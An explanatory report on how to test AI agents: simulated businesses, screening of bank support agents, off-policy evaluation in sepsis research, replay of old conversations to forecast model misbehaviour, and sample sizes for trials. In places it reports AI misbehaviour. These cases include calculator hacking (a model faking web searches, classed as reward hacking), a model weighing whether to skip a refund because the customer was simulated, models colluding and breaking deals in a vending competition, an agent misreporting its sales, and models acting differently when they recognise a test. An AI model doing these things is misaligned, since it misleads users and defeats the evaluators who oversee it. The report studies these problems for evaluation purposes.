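Ahmed and Khalil compared how often eight kinds of setback occurred in GPT-6.1 Sol's trials and in Cairo. For six kinds, the plausible ranges for the simulated and real rates overlapped. This test is lenient when a real rate comes from only a few cases, because its range is then wide. For example, real technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, which gives a plausible range of 27% to 85%.

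The other two setbacks happened too often in Memphis. All 44 long car rides ran late, compared with 4 of 6 in Cairo, and shops more often lacked what a worker first asked for.

A simulation can also produce a realistic overall rate while misrepresenting the people and businesses behind it. The simulated technicians who wired the lamps kept all 20 of their promises, and a single unreliable shop accounted for all six broken ones. The combined rate was still compatible with the real one, but a plan that relied on those technicians was safer than it would have been in Cairo. If each delay on the day of collection lasted two hours, realistic lateness would have reduced the number of lamps in each trial with the hint by between 1.2 and 2.3.

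Their version of the simulation lemma bounds how much such errors can change the score. They divide the errors into three kinds, which need different remedies.

| Kind of error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: the model departs from the facts it was given | A shop fails to mention the technician next door, although the file says it should | Checking each trial against the file |
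| Estimation: the facts come from too few observations | The rate at which technicians are late | More real attempts, about 13 to get this rate within 10 points |
| Coverage: nobody observed the situation | The stock of a shop that no worker visited | Exploring more of the city |

A second language model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked every trial for bias. In GPT-6.1 Sol's ten trials, it found one error that plausibly changed the number of lamps and another that might have. It could not find the problem with the technicians, because each behaved exactly as the file specified.

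None of the checks measures coverage error. Among the entries in the simulator's log that named a business, the share that named only businesses the workers or the agent had dealt with in Cairo was 67.3% without the hint and 75.1% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 spent more of its trials among businesses that neither had dealt with there, so more of its score depends on guesses about the city. Training an agent in Memphis would probably make this worse, because the agent would learn plans that nobody tried in the real attempt.

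Ahmed and Khalil say they have no evidence that an agent's score in the Memphis simulation predicts how it would do with real workers. To get that evidence, they would need to have several agents attempt the real task in Cairo and check whether those that did better there also did better in the simulation.

### Simulated vending machines and real shops

Andon Labs, an AI testing company, has run both simulated and real businesses. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an agent finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and keeps a vending machine stocked. The second version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, far more than the best models do.

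Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first real counterpart, a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. A second *Project Vend* report, from December 2025, describes much better results with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But the agent also had new tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, so the improvement cannot be credited to the newer models alone.

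Andon Labs then moved on to harder businesses.

| Business | Period | Model | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Office shops, second phase | Later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Shop in San Francisco | From April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the start | Started with $100,000; doing poorly by mid-2026 |
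| Café in Stockholm | From April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.5 | Lost 6,000 (currency not given) in a few months under Gemini |
| Simulated machines in competition | Results from August 2026 | Claude Opus 5, the winner | Average final balance of $11,182 |

The San Francisco shop's starting money and model come from *When an AI agent opens a new store*, and the result of the simulated competition comes from Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The café's loss and the verdict on the shop come from *Vending-Bench* (2026), a talk by Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs. Earlier press reports made the café look worse. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* reports that less than $5,000 was left of a budget of over $21,000, after sales of just over $5,700. Much of the budget had gone on setting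 up the café, whereas Petersson's figure leaves out fixed costs.

These results do not show how well Vending-Bench predicts real profits, because no row compares the same model, with the same tools, in a real business and a simulation of it. The real customers were also unusual. Anthropic's staff enjoyed tricking the agent, and newspaper coverage brought extra visitors to the café while Gemini was running it, which makes the later comparison with GPT-5.5 unfair. In the simulation, the best models earn a small fraction of what a skilled person could, but Petersson said he did not think humans could do much better with the real office machine (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has a commercial interest in that view, but an office fridge may also offer less room for a clever strategy.

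The real businesses are most useful for revealing problems that nobody had thought to simulate. In an anecdote quoted by Willison (2026), the café's agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Under GPT-5.5, the agent defended the café's opening hours by saying it had made no sales outside them, although the café had never been open at those times.

A simulation may also change how an agent behaves. In Vending-Bench, Anthropic's Fable model considered skipping a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called *evaluation awareness*, makes the result hard to interpret, because the same agent might have given a real customer the refund.

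Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and simulates only what happens next. Petersson reports that this makes models much less likely to notice that they are in a simulation, especially in the first few exchanges. His team used the method after Gemini, which was running a real radio station, agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. They repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A single incident could not have provided these rates, but even 25 refusals out of 25 are compatible with a true rate of agreement as high as 11%.

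### Screening agents before live tests

The Brazilian digital bank Nubank uses simulated customers for a more limited purpose, to decide which versions of an agent are worth testing on real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank developed a support agent that handles requests about bank cards. Simulated customers talk to each new version, and a program simulates the replies from the bank's systems, so no real card is cancelled or reissued. A version qualifies for a live test if it beats the current one by a standard set in advance.

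To check the simulator, the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four earlier versions of the agent. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The researchers call the correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real failure rates high, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in eight. A simpler simulator, in which one language model played the customer and another played the bank's systems, ranked the best version last.

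The simulated customers were also far too talkative. Real customers used 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of conversations, but simulated customers did so in only 22.4%. A simulator can still be useful for screening if faults like these affect the old and new versions about equally.

Two of the agents that passed the screening then went into live tests, in which some customers got the new agent and others got the old one. The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a human. The satisfaction score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not.

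| Change tested | Self-service rate | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| New card agent instead of the older, narrower one | +4.90 points | +36.69 points |
| Open-weight model in place of the previous model in the new agent | +8.82 points | −1.21 points, not statistically significant |

The open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was Qwen3.5. It was one of 29 configurations the team tried in over 16,000 simulated conversations, far more than it could reasonably have tried on customers. Qwen3.5 failed 35.2% of the simulated checks on whether it had looked up a card's status, compared with 2.4% for the existing model, so the team revised Qwen3.5's instructions before the live test.

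The live results show that both changes helped, but not how much the simulation contributed. The first test compared the new agent with an older one that handled fewer kinds of request, so it does not show whether the version that did best in simulation would also have beaten the other four in live use. Two of the paper's authors also work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

Because Nubank's systems are simulated, screening cannot show whether the real ones respond slowly, lose a change or reissue the wrong card. The bank also relies on live tests to detect small differences between versions. Since only versions that pass the screening reach customers, the bank does not learn how many good versions it rejects. To find out, it would have to run live tests of some versions that narrowly failed in simulation but seemed safe enough to try.

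## Can records of past behaviour show how a new agent will behave?

Records of an old agent's behaviour are a good guide to a new agent that acts much like it. As the two diverge, or as the task gets longer, fewer records apply to the new agent, and estimates of its performance become very noisy or come to depend on a model. Research on sepsis treatment shows how misleading such estimates can be. OpenAI has used records more practically, by having a new model continue old conversations, but its forecasts were still no better overall than assuming nothing would change.

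### Reweighting old records

A hospital can't let an untested program choose drug doses to see how many patients survive. But it has records of how doctors treated thousands of earlier patients and how those patients fared. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records produced by one policy, here the doctors' decisions, to estimate how well a different policy would do.

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to records in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would have. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the formula as

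$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of records, $R_n$ is the total reward in record $n$, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

Suppose doctors chose between two treatments by tossing a coin at each of ten steps, while the new policy always makes one particular choice. The probability that a record matches the new policy at all ten steps is $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 records match. Each of those gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get zero.

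If 80% of patients would survive under the new policy, this estimate has a standard error of about 29 percentage points. It can exceed 100%, since twelve matching survivors would give an estimate of 123%. Researchers therefore often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. In this example, that gives the survival rate among the matching patients, with a standard error of about 13 points. The 10,000 records are then no more informative than treating ten new patients. With twenty steps, the chance that any record matched would be only 1%.

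A new policy that stays closer to the old one wastes far fewer records. If the new policy made the particular choice 60% of the time instead of always, the 10,000 records would be about as informative as 6,800 records collected under that policy.

The basic estimate is right on average if the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take, and if the records include everything that influenced both the old choices and their results. Doctors don't choose treatments at random with known probabilities, so analysts also have to estimate how likely each choice was. When the estimate fails, it is usually because it depends on a few unusual patients.

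### Predicting what the records lack

*Fitted Q evaluation* can also use records that match the new policy at only some of the steps. It learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy afterwards. The method starts with a rough guess and repeatedly replaces it with the function that best fits

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_f \sum \Big( f(s,a) - \big[\, r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{new}}(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s',a') \big] \Big)^2$$

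The outer sum covers every recorded step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$. The square brackets contain the recorded reward plus the current guess of the discounted value of following the new policy from the next state. The estimate is the average of the final $Q$ over the patients' starting states, using the new policy's actions.

In the coin-tossing example, about 5,000 records contain the right treatment at any given step, although only 10 contain it at every step. Fitted Q evaluation combines steps from different records. This works if the state includes everything in a patient's history that affects what happens next, the fitted function is flexible enough, and the records cover the actions the new policy takes. Where the records don't cover those actions, the function has to extrapolate. If its estimate is too high, that estimate becomes part of the target for earlier steps, and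 the error spreads backwards.

Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar error when they used a learned model of patients to estimate the value of a new sepsis policy. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. Under the doctors' policy, 21% of patients died, which gave a value of about 30 after discounting. The model's estimate for the new policy was about 70, although saving every patient in a stay of average length would have given only about 50. The estimate in effect implied no deaths and much shorter stays.

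The *doubly robust* estimator starts with a fitted $Q$ and uses importance sampling to correct it. It works backwards from the last step of each record:

$$\hat V_t = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a) + \rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the new and old probabilities at step $t$, and the estimate is the average of $\hat V_0$ over all records. SureSim corrects a robot simulator in much the same way, by adding the average error measured in paired trials. The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either $Q$ or the old probabilities are correct, but can be wrong on average if neither is. The correction is also noisy when the two policies differ a lot, because it multiplies the same ratios as importance sampling.

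In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, a weighted doubly robust estimator made the learned policy look better than the doctors', but a version of importance sampling that used no model showed no clear advantage. They explain that some of the model's overestimate of the learned policy's performance had carried over into the doubly robust estimate.

### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about the best balance between the two. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a program that had learned doses from intensive care records, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how they built it from the records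 of 17,083 patients in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. The program chose one of five levels for each treatment, giving 25 possible actions, and its reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, an AI program's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. But the comparison used only old records, and the program had not treated any patients.

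Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, oddly, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the published analysis. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same effect in similar data. They explained that importance sampling evaluates a policy of never treating by keeping only the patients who received neither treatment, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

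Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that this made the no-drug score meaningless, but denied that the same bias explained their program's score. They argued that if the bias were strong, the program would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give, and less fluid. Their reply rules out the crudest version of the problem, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment happened to match the program's advice were typical.

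There may have been very few such patients. Gottesman and colleagues learned a policy from the same database, also with 750 states, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always copying the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's five developers, also worked on this analysis.

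In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues noted that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the program's preferred action more than 5% of the time. The program therefore mostly recommends treatments that doctors already use, but the chance that a patient's record matches all its recommendations shrinks with each decision. Even if doctors made the recommended choice half the time, only about one stay in 8,000 would match it for 13 blocks in a row.

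As another check on the model of patients, a simulation of the doctors' own policy predicted a mortality of 22.47%, close to the real figure of 22.5%. This suggests the model is accurate under the doctors' policy, but it is little evidence of the model's accuracy in situations that only the new policy would reach.

Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the program and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed too low for hours while the program recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that Jeter's model was different from theirs, that it was trained only on patients who had received both treatments, and that one patient's case was little evidence. They also wrote that their own program was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

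### Reasons that nobody recorded

More records would reduce the noise in these estimates, but they would not help if doctors acted on something the records leave out. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look very ill to the doctor at the bedside. A drug raises everyone's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and doctors give it mostly to those who look very ill.

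| Invented patients with identical records | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look very ill | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Look less ill | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 340 (85%) |
| All | 500 | 335 (67%) | 500 | 390 (78%) |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row will conclude that the drug lowers survival by 11 points. Importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimator all lead to the same mistake, however many records are used. Gottesman and colleagues warn that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every reason behind clinicians' treatment decisions, so researchers have to ask clinicians what they consider when making them.

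A popular informal check has the same weakness. Researchers plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the program recommends. Deaths are often lowest where the two agree, but this is weak evidence for the program, because Gottesman and colleagues found similar curves when they replaced its recommendations with random doses or with no treatment at all. The sickest patients receive the largest doses and are the most likely to die, so their doses are far from almost any recommendation.

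Training on the records can make matters worse. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a suggestion by Jeter and colleagues that a learner may favour rare treatments for severely ill patients. Many of these patients die, so the usual treatments have reliably poor results, while a rare treatment may have a high but noisy estimate. A learner that picks the highest estimate will then recommend the rare treatment, another example of the optimizer's curse. The learner's advice can also depend on arbitrary details. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

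### Sepsis research in 2025 and 2026

The timing of the records is another source of error. According to Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research*, Shengpu Tang of Emory University and colleagues found a misalignment in most reinforcement learning papers on sepsis from the past decade, including their own. This misalignment lets later information leak into earlier decisions. For example, if an analyst pairs the dose given between 8 a.m. and noon with the average blood pressure over the same four hours, that average already reflects the effect of the dose.

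In the team's simulations, policies trained with this error gave too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. After the team fixed the error, the learned policy did not change mortality. Testing on old records had not exposed the problem because the test records contained the same error.

Dividing records into fixed time blocks can also cause problems by itself, because doctors act at irregular intervals. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a simulated trial in which policies trained on regular intervals adapted poorly to unpredictable timing. The usual evaluation, on records divided in the same way, could not detect this problem.

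Some researchers still report large benefits from records alone. *TECM* (2025) claims that its policy for giving heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to surgical patients with sepsis cuts mortality from 1.83% to 0.74%. No patient received treatment under the policy, so these are estimates of what would have happened. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that off-policy values cannot rank policies trained on different rewards. It instead measures whether patients did better when doctors' decisions agreed with each policy. Its regression can adjust for recorded differences between patients but not for unrecorded ones.

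The OVISS study examined when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, in septic shock. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy recommended starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors. The developers trained the policy on more than 3,500 patients and tested it on the records of nearly 11,000 others, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. Patients whose care matched the policy's recommendations died less often in hospital.

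*ABC’S of AI* recommends caution because this benefit is larger than earlier evidence suggests. In randomised trials, patients given drugs of this type had 0.95 times the risk of death of other patients (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04), so the drugs may have no effect on survival. The paper adds that some further analyses of those trials support the idea that timing matters.

A randomised trial is now testing when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that alternate between starting it early, when the dose of other vasopressors is 0.1, and late, when that dose is 0.4. The trial has 2,050 patients and was due to finish collecting its main results in July 2026, according to Biotech Hunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. It will show whether starting early is generally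 better, but not whether OVISS gives good advice about individual patients.

Trials have already tested a related idea, giving vasopressors before patients have received all their fluids. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, found that two large randomised trials showed no gain in survival. Studies of records had disagreed, which the review attributes to differences in how ill the patients were and in how researchers defined "early" vasopressors and "complete" fluids. The AI Clinician also favours more vasopressors and less fluid. The trials are a reason to doubt large benefits estimated from records, although they don't refute the AI Clinician, because they gave everyone the same early treatment.

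The AI Clinician has run in hospitals only in the background, without guiding treatment. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* sets out a study in four British intensive care units. MedPath describes it as running in "shadow mode", meaning that the doctors on duty do not see the advice. A second study planned to include 64 participants, but AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists its status as unknown and its last update as February 2023. Neither seems to have published results. Shadow mode can show whether the software works on live data and how often doctors would disagree with it, but not whether patients would do better on its advice, since nobody follows it. *Medical world models* (2026) concludes that any policy learned from records of past treatment needs testing on new patients.

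### Old conversations, new replies

A chatbot's developer can give an old conversation to a new model, whereas a hospital cannot rerun a past patient's treatment under a new policy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI reuses old conversations. OpenAI picks real conversations at random, cuts each one off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. The share of replies with each fault is the forecast. After the release, the same checker examines the new model's real conversations.

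The new model writes only one reply to each opening, so ten old choices do not have to match. However, the method does not show how users would react to the reply. Williams and colleagues say that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their early estimates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, after software had removed identifying details. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

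They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's usual set of hard prompts, which cover only banned content and had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

| Test | Replayed conversations | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, for banned content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 right (92%) | Hard prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
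| Direction of change, for all banned content | 20 of 27 right | Hard prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, banned content | 6 of 9 | Hard prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, all categories | 11 of 20 | No change: 9 of 20 |

The 92% and 54% come from only 13 cases. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any extremism prompt, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction.

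The assumption that rates would not change was a much harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay did better than this baseline in slightly more than half of the 20 categories, but its average score across all of them was no better. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers can't use replay only where it works best, because they don't know in advance which rates will change that much.

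Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 2 to 4 the same as one from 200 to 400. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-5.4's misbehaviour ranged from about 2 to more than 300 cases per 100,000 replies, and any forecast that separates rare faults from common ones will correlate well over such a range. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming no change.

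Williams and colleagues made some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release. They registered one set on 6 March 2026, then improved their method and registered a new set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against. The lead over the hard prompts was statistically significant with the April forecasts but not with the March ones. After the corrections it was only just significant, and they do not treat that result as confirmation.

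### The calculator error

The largest miss was *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues class it as reward hacking. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and they later found it by running their automatic audit on replayed conversations for that model, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fault, which was fairly common and which the researchers already knew to look for.

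Predicting how often the behaviour would happen was harder. It occurred 11.0 times per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2. Replay predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations. Let $A$ be the rate of a fault when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, $B$ the rate when it continues its own, and $C$ its real rate after release. Then

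$$\frac{A}{C} = \frac{A}{B} \times \frac{B}{C}$$

The ratio $A/B$ shows the effect of changes in what people talk about, since only the openings differ. The ratio $B/C$ shows the effect of unrealistic features of the replay, such as tools that respond differently. As with the model gap and the reward gap, the two errors can partly cancel.

For the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in conversation can explain at most that much of the calculator error. That leaves a factor of at least 8 for the replay. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between ChatGPT's software and the software they used to generate the replies, which they have since fixed.

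Simulating tools realistically will remain difficult, because a tool's response can depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. At Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues simulate any tool that changes something but can keep the real connection for tools that only look up information.

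OpenAI tried a more elaborate version on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A language model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both the simulator and the judge were GPT-5.4, so a different judge might tell them apart more often. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in its own replayed sessions and in the real ones, which is better evidence for the method.

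### What old conversations leave out

Replay assumes people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Rates of misbehaviour in a typical category varied more within a single release than between consecutive releases, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of that. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, but even those will not include the new jobs people give a model once it can do more, so the coverage problem remains.

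Rare faults are also easy to miss. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better. An outsider could therefore detect large differences between models, but not small ones.

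### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replay is that it looks like ordinary use, so it should cause less evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They also checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for discussion of how someone would oversee or grade it.

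| Source of transcripts | Identified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Alignment tests | 98.9% or more | 1.20% to 26.80% | 61.87% to 76.03% |
| Capability tests, such as coding and mathematics | 98.9% or more | None found | 0.84% or more |

In replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. The copies mostly recognised tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Some real conversations have the same signs, because people bring the model their homework or try out its abilities.

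The first column shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it considered this while working. The other two columns depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they miss any recognition it leaves out. Recognising a test also may not change what a model does, since it may do exactly the same work on a mathematics problem whether or not it recognises the test.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results will not show how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it believes it is being tested, and in 2% otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in about 0.12% of test cases. If it mistakes 5% of ordinary conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 1.9% of those conversations, a rate 16 times as high. Adding test cases would make the 0.12% estimate more precise but would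 not bring it closer to 1.9%.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is, as with the refund that a model considered skipping in Vending-Bench. Testers who find that a model is highly aware of being tested therefore need to compare its behaviour in cases it recognises as tests with its behaviour in cases it does not, rather than simply lowering its score.

The good results for replay come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model would instead continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference in style. Replay also cannot replace tests of rare and dangerous situations, which ordinary conversations seldom contain. Testers have to construct those situations, and GPT-5.2 identified almost every constructed test as a test.

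## How should an agent be tested in the real world, and how many trials are enough?

A good real-world test measures an outcome that played no part in the agent's training, and compares it with what would have happened without the agent. A few dozen trials can reveal a large difference between two agents, but detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes hundreds. Showing that a self-driving car kills no more people than human drivers do takes hundreds of millions of miles. Most developers can't run a trial that long before release, so they also need to release an agent in stages and keep measuring.

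### Choosing an outcome and a baseline

The ordering agent learned to maximise the shop's takings, so the owner would do better to test it by profit after refunds and by the share of regular customers who still come three months later. The owner should choose the measures before the test starts. If someone checks ten unrelated outcomes of an agent that has no effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show an apparent effect.

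In the first example, the shop actually made 60 a week with the agent. Whether that is good depends on what the shop would have made without it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls this the *baseline value*, the value attained from the present state onwards if nobody deploys the agent. Theorists more often compare an agent with the best possible policy. If that policy would make 100, the agent falls 40 short, but the owner can't decide from that whether to keep it. The agent is suboptimal but worth having if the owner's own orders would have made 50, and it is doing harm if they would have made 70.

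The baseline includes what people would have gone on to achieve without the agent. In a small worked example, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good state that people had already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would still make. A before-and-after comparison leaves out the second part, so if a shop's sales are already growing, the agent gets credit for growth that would have happened anyway.

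A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline too, so Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point to measure how bad a result is. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, roughly as if the benefits of human effort had disappeared. They call a performance $V$ *η-catastrophic* if

$$V \le \eta\, V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)\, V^{\emptyset}$$

where $V^{\emptyset}$ is the baseline value, $V^{\perp}$ is the orthogonal value and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. If the shop has a baseline of 70 and an orthogonal value of −30, an agent that makes 60 has lost a tenth of the difference, and one that makes −30 has lost all of it. Nobody knows how to measure the orthogonal value of a real shop, so for now this scale is more useful in theory than in testing.

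An owner of twenty shops could estimate the baseline more easily by giving the agent to ten shops chosen at random and using the other ten for comparison. This works only if the agent does not affect the other shops. If it cuts prices and draws away their customers, the comparison will exaggerate the agent's benefit.

Many live tests compare a new agent with an old one. Alcobaça and colleagues did this at Nubank, so their results show that the new agent was better than its predecessor, but not whether customers would have been better off with human staff.

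### How many trials?

If an agent fails independently with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this chance is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. An agent that has not failed in 300 trials could therefore still have a failure rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For $n$ trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$.

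| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

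Comparing two policies takes more trials than most people expect. If their true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of trials needed for each is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For success rates of 70% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 trials per policy.

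| True success rates | Trials needed for each policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 70% and 90% | 59 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |

Robotics researchers often run 50 trials or fewer. With 50 trials of each policy, they would detect an improvement in success rate from 70% to 80% only about one time in five. Adding simulated trials, as SureSim does, can sometimes reduce the number of real trials needed.

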